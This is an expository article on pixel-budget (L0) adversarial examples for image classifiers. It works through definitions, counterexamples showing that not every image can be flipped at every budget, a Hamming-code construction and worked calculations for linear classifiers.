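# Adversarial examples under a pixel budget: does one exist for every input and every budget?

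## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Most classifiers in use are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose parameters training has adjusted on many labelled pictures. Even when a network is very accurate, a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can often make it return a wrong label, although a person still sees the same object. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) report that two research groups demonstrated this weakness in 2013.

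"Slightly" here refers to the number of pixels changed. An adversary may repaint at most k pixels of a picture, in any colours, and k is called the pixel budget. The one-pixel attack drew attention to how small this budget can be. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes the attack as an evolutionary algorithm's search for a single pixel, and a colour for it, that make the network err. Even a perfect search cannot succeed for every picture, budget and wrong label, because no change of pixels alters the output of a constant classifier, which gives every image the same label. But nobody has a use for such a classifier, and the example leaves open for which other classifiers, for what share of pictures and at what budgets a successful change exists.

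### Pictures as numbers, labels as scores

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale pixel contributes one number, its brightness, and a colour pixel contributes three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually hold whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers tend to rescale to run from 0 to 1. An image is valid if every number in it lies within the range. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the field by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), describes the three collections that most of the experiments use. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, from which experimenters commonly use a selection in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels.

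The network computes a score for each label on its list and returns the label with the highest score. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call the raw scores logits. A last step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one and so look like probabilities. It keeps their order, so it never changes the label. The margin is the score of the current label minus the highest score of any other label. Suppose a picture gets 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and -1 for "ship". The margin is 0.9, and the label changes once alterations to the picture push the margin below zero. Whether 0.9 is a large margin depends on how much a single pixel can change the scores, which varies between networks.

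A label's decision region is the set of all images that a classifier gives that label. An adversary starts with an image inside one region and tries to move it out.

### What a pixel budget permits

The L0 distance between two images is the number of positions at which they differ. For bit strings, this count is called the Hamming distance. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that L0 limits how many pixels an adversary alters, but not how much each one changes. Changing a pixel from black to white therefore counts the same as making it a shade lighter.

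The L∞ distance, which is more common in this literature, is the largest change to any single number, so an adversary with an L∞ budget may change every pixel, but each only a little. Brightening a mid-grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels by one step on the 0 to 255 scale gives an L∞ distance of 1/255 and an L0 distance of 1,024, since all 1,024 pixels change.

The L0 ball of radius k around an image consists of all valid images that differ from it in at most k pixels. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) includes validity in its definition of a budget by requiring every value in the altered image to lie between 0 and 1. Without this condition, an adversary could set one pixel to a million and overwhelm the effect of all the others. Even with it, a 32 by 32 colour image with 256 levels per colour has about 17 billion neighbours at a distance of one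 pixel. Changes within a small budget can still be easy to see. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, remark that the changed pixels usually have a completely different colour from their surroundings and stand out.

Colour has caused a fair amount of confusion over what to count. A 32 by 32 colour image has N = 1,024 pixels but n = 3,072 coordinates, since each pixel carries three numbers. Turning a pure red pixel white changes one pixel and two coordinates (green and blue). Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs, and they see little meaning in a distance that lets an attacker change one colour plane but not another. Earlier work by Papernot and colleagues counted the channels separately, as Levine and Feizi (2019) point out in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*.

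A result counted in pixels does not convert exactly into one counted in coordinates. Changing p pixels changes at most 3p coordinates, and changing c coordinates affects at most c pixels. So if at least p pixels must change before an image's label does, the smallest number of coordinates that must change is between p and 3p, and the definitions alone don't determine where. The difference can be large in practice. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran one attack against the same CIFAR-10 network under both rules. The network was wrong on 81.0% of the images when the attack could change 24 pixels, and on 38.3% when it could change 24 coordinates. Guarantees have the same ambiguity. Levine and Feizi compare their own ImageNet guarantee, which for the median image covers any change to 16 pixels, with one by Lee and colleagues that covers "1 pixel", where "pixel" means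 a single colour channel.

### Which change counts as a success

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any label other than the current one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model assigns a label the adversary chose in advance, so if the target is "ship", a change that yields "dog" fails. Yuan and colleagues note that the two tasks coincide when there are only two labels. With more labels, the targeted task is at least as hard, and the results depend on how the target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner report results for three choices: a random wrong label, the wrong label that was easiest to reach, and the one that was hardest. On ImageNet they tried 100 random targets per image to save computing time. The easiest-target variant amounts to an untargeted attack.

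Definitions of a successful attack also differ in what the new label must disagree with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature by this criterion in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. Under "prediction change", the attack succeeds if the classifier labels the altered image differently from the original. Under "error region", it succeeds only if the new label is wrong for what the altered image now depicts. Under "corrupted instance", it succeeds if the new label differs from the true label of the original image.

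If the classifier labelled the original correctly and the alteration leaves the true label unchanged, all of these definitions agree. They disagree when the alteration changes what the picture shows, and a moderate pixel budget is enough for that. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The prediction-change definition counts it as a failure if the classifier now correctly answers "5", while the error-region definition counts it as a failure if the classifier still answers "3". This was not an isolated case, at least for digits. Tramèr and colleagues built 100 altered digits with few changed pixels, and for 55% of them human labellers agreed on a digit other than the original.

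Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition, partly because a classifier that is always right then has no adversarial examples, whereas it can still have them under the other two definitions. But applying the error-region definition requires the true label of every altered image, and, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) observes, those labels are usually unavailable. The prediction-change definition requires only the classifier. From here on, "adversarial example" without qualification therefore means a valid image within the budget that the classifier labels differently from the original. For larger k, some of these are images on which a sensible classifier should change its answer.

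### The minimal budget, and four claims that sound alike

The minimal budget of an image x, written m(x), is the smallest number of pixel changes that alters its label. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) call a ball around x safe if every image in it keeps the original label, and they look for the largest safe radius. The minimal budget is one more than that radius. For a targeted attack, m(x, t) is the smallest number of pixel changes that gives x the label t. The untargeted m(x) is the smallest m(x, t) over all the wrong labels t.

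Both m(x, t) and m(x) can be infinite. If the classifier's list of labels includes a label t that no valid image receives, then m(x, t) is infinite for every image x. If the classifier is constant, m(x) is infinite for every x, which is presumably why *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines prediction-change robustness only for non-constant classifiers. For any non-constant classifier, m(x) is at most N, because an adversary who can change all N pixels can turn any image into any other.

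A change that fits into five pixels also fits into six. So an adversarial example exists at budget k exactly when k is at least m(x), and this makes it easy to write out four claims that people run together:

1. Every image has an adversarial example at every budget of one pixel or more: m(x) = 1 for all x.
2. Every image has an adversarial example at some budget: m(x) is finite for all x.
3. Most images have an adversarial example at a given budget k: m(x) ≤ k for more than half of them, or for whatever share the claim names.
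4. At least one image has an adversarial example at a given budget k: m(x) ≤ k for some x.

The "some budget" claim is true of every non-constant classifier, by the repainting argument above, so it is uninformative. The "at least one image" claim is also true of every such classifier, even for k = 1. If we change one image into another with a different label, one pixel at a time, the label must change at some step. The images just before and after that step differ in a single pixel but have different labels. They may well be meaningless blends that no camera would produce.

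The "every budget" claim is equivalent to the claim for a budget of one pixel, since the smallest budget is the hardest. An attack that succeeds on every image by changing ten pixels does not prove it.

The remaining claim, about "most images", is the substantive one, but it is incomplete until it specifies where the images come from. Test-set photographs, digits and random noise are different populations, and a classifier can be vulnerable on one and robust on another. The theorems of Shafahi and colleagues do specify the distribution. They show that if an image is drawn at random from a class with a given distribution, then with at least a stated probability, either the classifier mislabels the image or the image has an adversarial example within a stated distance.

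Each claim also has a stronger, targeted version that replaces m(x) with m(x, t) and adds "for every target". Even the "some budget" claim fails in its targeted version if any label is unreachable.

### Attacks, certificates and the truth between them

The minimal budget is a property of a classifier and an image, whether or not anyone can compute it. Diochnos and colleagues note that their own definitions likewise concern whether a nearby image with the wrong label exists, even where finding it may be computationally infeasible. An attack is a search for an adversarial example, and any example it finds gives an upper bound on the minimal budget. A certificate is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated budget of a given image, which gives a lower bound.

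Fix a set of images and a budget k. Let A(k) be the attack success rate, the share of these images for which a given attack found an adversarial example. Let E(k) be the share for which one exists, and C(k) the share that has a certificate. Then

A(k) ≤ E(k) ≤ 1 − C(k).

The left half holds because any adversarial example an attack finds exists. The right half holds because an image with a certificate has no adversarial example. Suppose that out of 1,000 images, an attack breaks 620 and certificates cover 250. The true share of images with an adversarial example then lies between 62% and 75%. The other 130 images remain undecided, and either the attack or the proof technique may have been too weak for them. A complete verifier could settle those too, since it is a program that, given enough time, either proves an image safe or returns an adversarial example.

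E(k) can only fall or stay level as the budget shrinks. If an attack's success rate falls too, there may be fewer adversarial examples, the remaining ones may be harder to find, or both. The success rate alone cannot separate these causes. The type of attack also matters. *σ-zero* (2024) distinguishes attacks that try to flip the label within a given budget k from attacks that look for the smallest change that flips it. To compare the two types at a fixed budget, its experiments discard every result from the second type that changed more than k features.

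Many papers report the complement of these shares. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still labels correctly under the attacks tested. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) states that certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy and that measured robust accuracy is an upper bound. *Stop Walking in Circles!* (2025) explains that a stronger attack lowers this upper bound, bringing it closer to the true worst-case accuracy.

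The three shares can be compared only if they refer to the same images, the same definition of success and the same way of counting changes. Papers can easily break this condition. Croce and colleagues, for instance, report a success rate over the images that the network first labelled correctly in one experiment and an error rate over all images in another. If a network is right on 80% of images and an attack breaks half of those, the success rate is 50%, but the error rate under attack is 60% because it includes the 20% that were wrong from the start. If certificates cover 45% of the correctly labelled images, the success rate is below the bound of 55%, but the error rate appears to exceed it.

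In Levine and Feizi's MNIST results, the median minimal budget is probably about 9 to 31 pixels. Their certificate for the median image rules out any adversarial change of up to 8 pixels, and the median successful attack needed 31. The inequality does not strictly establish this range, because the certificates cover the whole test set and each holds with a probability of at least 95%, while the attack ran on only 275 images and counted it as a success when the classifier declined to answer.

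## Counterexamples to the universal claim

The universal claim is that an adversary with any budget of one pixel or more can make any classifier give any image any label. A constant classifier is a counterexample because it gives every image the same label. The claim is still false if constant classifiers are excluded, because it fails for other reasons, even for some classifiers that are accurate and useful.

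### The constant classifier

A classifier that labels every image "3" has no adversarial example at any budget. Even at k = N, when the L0 ball contains every valid image, no image has a different label. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) define the robustness of a constant binary classifier as infinite in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*.

The proof compares the classifier's new label with its old one. If success depends instead on the true label of the altered image, as in the error-region definition, the constant classifier has adversarial examples, such as the 5 that Tramèr and colleagues made from a handwritten 3. Its minimal budget at a picture of a 3 is then the smallest number of pixels that must change to turn the picture into something else.

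The universal claim fails under that definition too, but the counterexample is now a classifier that is always right, to which Diochnos and colleagues assign infinite robustness. Nobody knows how to build one for photographs, but the universal claim covers all classifiers, including this one. Under the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the new label with the true label of the original, the constant classifier is a counterexample again. If it always answers 3, it has no adversarial examples at any budget for pictures of a 3, although it gets every other digit wrong even when the picture is unaltered.

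### Labels that no image receives

The targeted version of the claim fails even for some classifiers that are not constant. Suppose a network reduces an image to one number h, such as its average brightness minus one half, and gives three labels the scores h, -h and -0.1. The larger of the first two scores is the absolute value of h, which is never negative, so the third label never wins and every attack targeting it fails, whatever the starting image or pixel budget. The classifier is still not constant, because the first label wins on bright images and the second on dark ones, and an adversary who can change enough pixels can switch an image from one label to the other.

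Real networks can have this defect because their last step has the same form. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, called features. Each label has a weight vector, which is a list of weights of the same length, and a constant called the bias. The label's score is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights, plus the bias. Ignoring biases, if one label's weight vector is a weighted average of the other labels' vectors, its score is the same weighted average of their scores for every input, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. In the example, the three labels have weights 1, -1 and 0, and 0 is the average of the other two. The third label's bias of -0.1 also rules out a tie. With a bias of +0.1, the third label would win whenever h lay between -0.1 and 0.1.

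Most of the research on such labels concerns language models, which are classifiers because they choose the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a list of tens of thousands. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, proved a version of the averaging argument and looked for trapped words in six small language models. They counted between 2,009 and 6,155 per model, with the fewest in the models that had the most features. These counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the detector was approximate and its threshold was set to the lowest value that flagged at least 1,000 words. The flagged words still had much lower peak probabilities than the others. In one of the models with the fewest features, the 500 flagged words with the highest peak probabilities reached 0.004% on average, against 44.3% for the corresponding unflagged words.

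Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced the approximate detector with an exact test that includes the biases. They call a label "unargmaxable" if it can never have the highest score, and a "low-rank" output layer here has fewer features than labels. A label has the highest score when the features satisfy one linear inequality for each other label. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, either finds such features or proves that none exist. Since this is slow for a whole vocabulary, a quick search first looks for features that give each label the highest score, and the linear program tests only the labels for which the search fails.

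A test of 7 language models and 143 translation models found no unreachable tokens in the language models. Thirteen of the translation models, all from a single family of 32, had at least one. These tokens were mostly single characters and garbled fragments. Only two were stems of real words, and both were rare spellings for which the model had alternatives. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) used the same code to check two more language models and found no unreachable word in either.

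A shortage of features makes unreachable labels possible but not inevitable. Two features are enough to make any number of labels reachable. If the labels have weight vectors of equal length that point in different directions, each label scores highest when the feature vector points in the same direction as its weight vector. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) makes the general point that low rank restricts the probabilities a model can assign, but not which token can come first. Random weights also rarely make labels unreachable. With 10,000 labels, Grivas and colleagues expect none to be unreachable once there are more than about 30 features.

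An image classifier with ten labels and hundreds of features is even less likely to have a label that no input can produce. Unreachable outputs become more likely when a network can attach several tags to one picture, because the number of possible combinations is enormous. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, give the smallest case: with two features and three tags, only 6 of the 8 combinations can occur, whatever the weights. They also trained networks with output layers of various widths on OpenImages, a photograph collection, using 8,933 tags. With more than 200 features, every combination in the test set was reachable. With narrower layers, some were not, so the network could not have tagged those test pictures correctly.

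All these tests assume that the features can take any combination of values within a wide range. A label that fails is unreachable as long as the network's features stay within that range, but a label that passes may be unreachable too, because the earlier layers may not produce the features it needs from any valid input. The count of 13 models out of 150 is therefore a minimum. Unreachable labels do not by themselves prevent an untargeted attack, which needs only one other label to be reachable.

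### Budgets short of the whole picture

The untargeted claim fails as well, for a non-constant classifier that uses all its labels. Suppose the classifier labels an image "white" if every pixel is pure white and "other" otherwise. Changing the label of the all-black image requires changing all N pixels to white, so that image has no adversarial example at any budget from 1 to N - 1. For an all-black image of MNIST's size, changing any 783 of the 784 pixels leaves the label the same.

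Most other images are hard to flip too, because each needs as many changes as it has pixels that are not white. In a random black-and-white image, that is about half of them. For a larger family of classifiers, which check whether s chosen pixels are all white, Diochnos and colleagues calculate that the average minimal budget over all black-and-white images is exactly s/2 + 2^(-s), or about 392 when s = 784. Most images need close to the average. By the normal approximation, changing up to 350 pixels can flip only about 0.15% of random images, while changing up to 434 can flip 99.9%. If pixels can take 256 shades of grey, few pixels in a random image are pure white, and the average rises to about 781. About one in 20 of these images has no white pixels and needs all 784 changes.

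Shi and colleagues state in a footnote that no input of a non-constant yes-or-no classifier can require flipping every one of its features. The all-black image is a counterexample, because changing its label takes all N flips, and N - 1 are never enough. The error does not affect their algorithm, which counts such images correctly. A black-and-white image can need all N flips only if the classifier gives one label to that image's photographic negative and the other label to every other image.

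### What every non-constant classifier does have

Two weaker claims hold for every non-constant classifier. Every image has an adversarial example at budget N, because changing all N pixels can turn it into any image with a different label. At least one image has an adversarial example at budget 1, because changing one image pixel by pixel into another with a different label must change the label at some step.

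The one-pixel walk also proves that if a classifier uses more than one label, changing a single pixel can flip at least one image with each label it uses. When the walk starts inside a decision region and ends outside it, the last image before the first exit is in the region but differs by only one pixel from an image outside it. Dai and Gifford (2021) likewise observe, in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, that unless a class fills the whole image space, some of its images are not robust.

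Binary search quickly finds a step at which the label changes. Each round labels the image in the middle of the walk. Its label must differ from that of at least one of the two ends, so the next round searches the half between the middle and that end. For two images that differ in all 784 pixels, ten rounds are enough. But images that a single pixel can flip may be extremely rare. For the classifier that looks for an all-white picture, one change can flip only 785 of the 2^784 black-and-white images of 784 pixels, namely the white image and the 784 images that differ from it in one pixel.

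Between one pixel and N pixels, the answer depends on the shape of the decision regions. An image x has no adversarial example at budget k exactly when every image in the L0 ball of radius k around x has the same label as x, which means that the ball lies entirely inside one decision region. Therefore:

Every image has an adversarial example at budget k if and only if no decision region contains a whole L0 ball of radius k.

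This criterion explains the earlier cases. A constant classifier has only one region, which contains every ball. For the classifier that detects an all-white image, the "other" region contains the ball of radius N - 1 around the all-black image.

Shi and colleagues use essentially the same criterion to measure trained networks exactly. Their procedure starts with a decision region and, in each round, removes every image that has a one-pixel neighbour outside what remains. The images left after k rounds are the centres of the balls of radius k that fit inside the region. Listing the images is infeasible, since there are 2^256 black-and-white images of even 16 by 16 pixels, so they converted small networks into logical circuits on which a computer can perform each round and count the remaining images.

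They applied the method to two networks that distinguish a handwritten 1 from a handwritten 2 and differ only in the random numbers that started their training. The networks had similar accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%, but different minimal budgets. Averaged over all 2^256 possible images, the minimal budget was 11.77 pixels for the more accurate network and 3.62 for the other. The largest minimal budgets were 27 and 13. So there is an image for which changing 26 or fewer pixels never changes the more accurate network's classification, and the universal claim fails for an ordinary trained network as well as for an artificial rule. The averages were lower on actual test digits, at 4.47 and 2.61 pixels, than on all possible images, most of which would look like noise. For some test digits, changing a single pixel changed the less accurate network's classification.

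### A classifier that one pixel always flips

Some classifiers do satisfy the universal claim. The simplest labels a black-and-white image by whether its number of white pixels is even or odd, so changing any one pixel flips the label. This classifier gives each label to half of all images, but a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes shows that a classifier can satisfy the claim without an even split.

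There are 128 possible images of seven black-and-white pixels. Each pixel has a number from 1 to 7, written in binary as 001 to 111. An image's check value has three binary digits, one for each place in these numbers. A digit is 0 if the numbers of the white pixels have an even number of ones in that place, and 1 if they have an odd number. Images with the check value 000 are the codewords of the Hamming code. For example, an image in which only pixels 1, 2 and 3 are white is a codeword, because 001, 010 and 011 have an even number of ones in every place.

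Changing pixel j flips the bits of the check value where the binary form of j has a one. Changing pixel j of a codeword therefore gives the check value j, which is never 000, so no two codewords are neighbours. If an image has a nonzero check value j, changing pixel j gives 000 and changing any other pixel does not, so exactly one of its seven neighbours is a codeword. Thus the 128 images divide into 16 groups of eight, each consisting of a codeword and its neighbours.

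A classifier can label the 16 codewords A and the other 112 images B. An adversary can then flip any A image by changing any pixel, and any B image by changing the pixel whose number equals its check value. For example, if only pixels 1 and 2 are white, the check value is binary 011, or 3, and whitening pixel 3 produces a codeword. So m(x) = 1 for all 128 images. Because there are only two labels, the targeted claim also holds. If A covered fewer than 16 images, m(x) could not be 1 for every image, because each A image is within one pixel of only eight images, including itself.

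The rare label can be much rarer in larger pictures. With 1,023 pixels and ten-digit binary numbers, the same construction labels one image in 1,024 as A, and changing one pixel can still flip the label of any image. The all-white detector also has a rare label, yet its all-black image keeps its label unless every pixel changes. So the size of the regions doesn't determine whether a small change can flip every image. The arrangement of the images also matters. In the Hamming example, the A images are spread so evenly that every ball of radius 1 contains one, whereas the single white image leaves room for a ball of radius N - 1 around the all-black image.

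### Useful classifiers that are safe

The universal claim is false even when restricted to classifiers somebody would want to use. This restriction is reasonable, because none of the artificial classifiers discussed so far recognises anything.

Suppose each of two classes has a prototype, a typical image, and the two prototypes differ in D pixels. Suppose also that every image in a class differs from its prototype in at most r pixels. The nearest-prototype classifier counts the pixels in which a picture differs from each prototype and returns the label of the closer one. Let x belong to the first class, and let an adversary change at most k of its pixels. The altered image differs from the first prototype in at most r + k pixels. It must then differ from the second in at least D - (r + k) pixels, since otherwise the two prototypes would differ from each other in fewer than D. The first prototype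 remains the closer one as long as r + k is less than D - (r + k), that is, as long as

2(r + k) < D.

Under this condition, the classifier is right on every image of both classes, and no image of either class has an adversarial example at budget k. The proof also works for more than two classes if every pair of prototypes differs in at least D pixels. Box-NN, a classifier with certificates, develops the same idea with boxes instead of single prototypes.

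Suppose one prototype is entirely black and the other entirely white, both at MNIST's size, so that D = 784. Let pictures deviate from their prototype in up to r = 100 pixels. The condition then allows k = 291, so an adversary can repaint 37% of the picture as they please without changing the label. On black-and-white pictures, this classifier checks whether most pixels are black or white, which makes it a special case of the brightness-sum classifier that Dai and Gifford use. It still has fragile images, as the one-pixel walk requires, but they lie outside both classes. For example, a picture of random noise has about as many white pixels as black ones, so about a dozen changes will typically flip its label.

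No classifier can do better than 291 if the classes contain all the images that the description allows. Take any two images with different correct labels that differ in d pixels, and build the image halfway between them. The classifier gives this image only one label, which must differ from the correct label of at least one of the two. Any classifier that is right on both images therefore has a minimal budget of at most d/2, rounded up, on one of them. In the example, the closest images from opposite classes differ in 784 - 200 = 584 pixels, so no classifier that labels both correctly can be safe on both at a budget of 292.

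The distance between classes thus limits how robust an accurate classifier can be, and real classes can be much closer together than a black and a white square. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. For any classifier that labels both images correctly, the label changes within 20 pixels of each image and within 10 pixels of at least one.

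## Why fewer pixels mean fewer successes: a calculation by hand

An adversary allowed to change k + 1 pixels can choose to change only k, so the L0 ball of radius k lies inside the ball of radius k + 1. The share of images with an adversarial example, E(k), therefore cannot rise as k shrinks.

This argument depends on the budget being a maximum. An adversary who had to change exactly k pixels would fool the even-or-odd classifier on every image at k = 1 and on none at k = 2, because a second change always undoes the effect of the first.

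E(k), the cumulative distribution function of the minimal budget, is the share of images whose minimal budget is at most k. Suppose ten images have minimal budgets of 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 13, 20 and 60 pixels. Then E(20) is 90%, E(10) is 70%, E(5) is 60% and E(1) is 10%. Cutting the budget from 10 to 5 rules out success on only one more image, which needs 8 changes.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) plots robust accuracy at each budget, which is the complement of such a curve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a way to draw one with little computation. One runs an attack that looks for the smallest successful change to each image, sorts the images by the distances it finds, and sweeps a threshold along them. Since the attack may miss the smallest change, the measured success curve lies on or below E(k).

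Each classifier's curve moves in only one direction, but the curves of two classifiers can cross, as Scionis and colleagues stress. If one classifier has minimal budgets of 1 and 9 pixels on two images and another has 4 and 5, the second is safer at k = 3 (no images can be attacked successfully, compared with one) and the first is safer at k = 6 (one image, compared with two).

Nesting determines the direction in which E(k) changes with the budget, but not how fast it changes. For the even-or-odd classifier, E(k) is 100% at every budget of one pixel or more, and for a constant classifier it is always zero. For a linear classifier, we can calculate any image's minimal budget in a few lines of arithmetic.

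### The rule for a linear classifier

A linear classifier has no earlier layers, so its score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias. With two labels, it returns A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. For an image labelled A, the margin equals the score.

Each pixel has its own term in the sum, so the effect of changing it does not depend on the other pixels. Let pixel i have weight w_i and value x_i, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the weight is positive, the score falls most when the adversary sets the pixel to 0. If the weight is negative, it falls most when the adversary sets the pixel to 1. The largest drop that pixel i can cause is therefore

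- d_i = w_i x_i if w_i is positive,
- d_i = |w_i| (1 − x_i) if w_i is negative.

Now sort the drops from largest to smallest. No k pixels can lower the score by more than the sum of the k largest drops, since swapping one of these pixels for any other cannot increase the total. This gives the top-k rule:

The minimal budget is the smallest k for which the k largest drops add up to more than the margin. If all the drops add up to less than the margin, no budget is enough.

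*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves the rule for black-and-white inputs with this kind of exchange argument. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) extends the calculation to any range of values and to colour, where a pixel's drop is the sum of the drops from its three channels.

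The best change depends on whether the budget counts pixels or coordinates. Suppose changing the three channels of one pixel can lower the score by 1, 1 and 1, and changing those of another can lower it by 2, 0.2 and 0.1. An adversary who may change one pixel should choose the first, which lowers the score by 3 in total, but one who may change only one coordinate should choose the channel of the second pixel that lowers it by 2.

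### Six pixels

Let the weights be (3, −2, 1, 1, −0.5, 0.5) and the pixels (0.8, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4). Without a bias, the score is 2.4 − 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 3.4, so the label is A. The following table lists the drops in sorted order.

| Pixel | Weight | Value | Most damaging value | Drop | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
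| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 5.9 |

With a bias of 0, the margin is 3.4. Changing one pixel can reduce it by at most 2.4, but changing two can reduce it by 4.2, which takes the score to −0.8, so the minimal budget is 2 pixels.

A bias of 2 raises the margin to 5.4. The four most damaging pixels now contribute a total of 5.3, just short of the margin, so the adversary needs five. The margin has grown by about 60% but the minimal budget by 150%, because the adversary changes the most damaging pixels first and each further pixel contributes no more than the one before.

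With a bias of 2.6, the margin is 6.0, and changing all six pixels can reduce it by at most 5.9, so no budget is large enough to flip the label. The lowest possible score for a valid image is 0.1, so the classifier gives every valid image the same label, even though its weights are not zero and its score varies from image to image. If pixels could take values outside the range from 0 to 1, an adversary could flip the label by changing just one.

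Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, used an early form of the rule to train linear classifiers that withstand missing data. Their adversary deletes features by setting them to zero, and does the most damage by deleting those that contribute most to the margin. Deletion is weaker than repainting. In the six-pixel image with a bias of 0, an adversary who can only delete needs three pixels instead of two to flip the label, because setting pixel 2 to zero would raise the score. At a bias of 2, deletion cannot flip the label, because the useful deletions together lower the score by only 3.7.

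They also argue that a classifier should not put too much weight on any single feature, and the top-k rule shows why. Suppose an image has ten white pixels and the classifier has a bias of −5.5. If every weight is 1, the score is 4.5 and the adversary must blacken five pixels. If one weight is 5.5 and the other nine are 0.5, the score is again 4.5, but blackening one pixel is enough. The two classifiers have the same margin and the same total drop, but the minimal budget is five times as large for the first.

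Globerson and Roweis tested the idea on artificial data with 20 features. The formula that generated the labels gave one feature much more weight than the rest. As they deleted this feature from more of the test examples, a standard linear classifier made more errors, while their classifier's error rate stayed roughly constant. The test favours their method, since they deleted exactly the feature that a standard classifier would rely on most. On handwritten digits, the 50 most damaging pixel deletions made a 5 look much like a 3. So the pixels that matter most to a linear classifier may also be the ones people use to tell the digits apart.

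### Several labels

With more than two labels, a linear classifier has a separate set of weights for each. The current label's score minus a rival's score is again a weighted sum of the pixels, so the top-k rule gives the number of pixels that must change for that rival to overtake the current label. The untargeted minimal budget is the smallest of these numbers, because the label changes as soon as any rival overtakes it.

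For any classifier, linear or not, m(x) is never larger than m(x, t), so targeted attacks at a given k can never succeed on a larger share of images than untargeted ones. Suppose an image needs 4, 7 and 12 changes to reach its three wrong labels. At k = 5, an untargeted attack can succeed, but a randomly chosen target is reachable with probability 1/3. At k = 10, that probability is 2/3. Scionis and colleagues also run targeted attacks, but they use the target only to steer the search and accept any misclassification that results.

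A targeted attack is harder even for linear scores, because the target must beat every other label, not just the current one. Suppose an image has two pixels, p and q, both black, and the scores are 3 for label A, 4p for B and 3.5p + q for C, so the current label is A. Whitening p raises B to 4 and C to 3.5, which changes the label to B. C now beats A too, but not B. To reach C, the adversary must also whiten q, which raises C to 4.5 and leaves B at 4.

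The best value for a pixel can also lie between black and white. If whitening q adds only 0.4 to C, then whitening both pixels leaves C at 3.9, behind B at 4. But setting p to a light grey of 0.75 and q to white puts C ahead, at 3.025 against 3 for both A and B. An attack that tried only black and white would miss this. For a targeted attack, then, the number of pixels the target needs to overtake the current label, which the top-k rule gives, is only a lower bound on the true budget.

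*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes a similar problem in an attack on a digit-reading network. The attack looked for pixels that would raise the target label's output and lower the total output of all the other labels. Very few single pixels did both, so it searched for pairs. In the paper's example, brightening one pixel changes the target's output at a rate of +5 and the others' total at a rate of +0.1. For another pixel, the rates are −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they do, with rates of +4.5 and −5.9. The two pixels' effects add up here, so the pair does better only because there are two conditions to meet.

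### When pixel effects do not add up

In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel can depend on the values of others. Many networks pass their intermediate sums through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a network computes h = ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are the values of two pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and labels an image "white" if h is above one half. In a black image, h is 0. Changing either pixel alone, to any shade, leaves h at 0, so both one-pixel drops are zero. Changing both pixels to white raises h to 1 and flips the label.

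Barceló and colleagues use the same construction for n inputs, with the constant −(n − 1) instead of −1. For n = 784, this gives the all-white detector for black-and-white images of MNIST's size. For the all-black image, all 784 one-pixel drops are zero, so sorting them would not reveal that changing every pixel works.

The interaction can be less abrupt. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* examines a small network that computes the same "both" function after rounding. When the first input is 1, moving the second from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When either input is close to 0, small changes have little effect.

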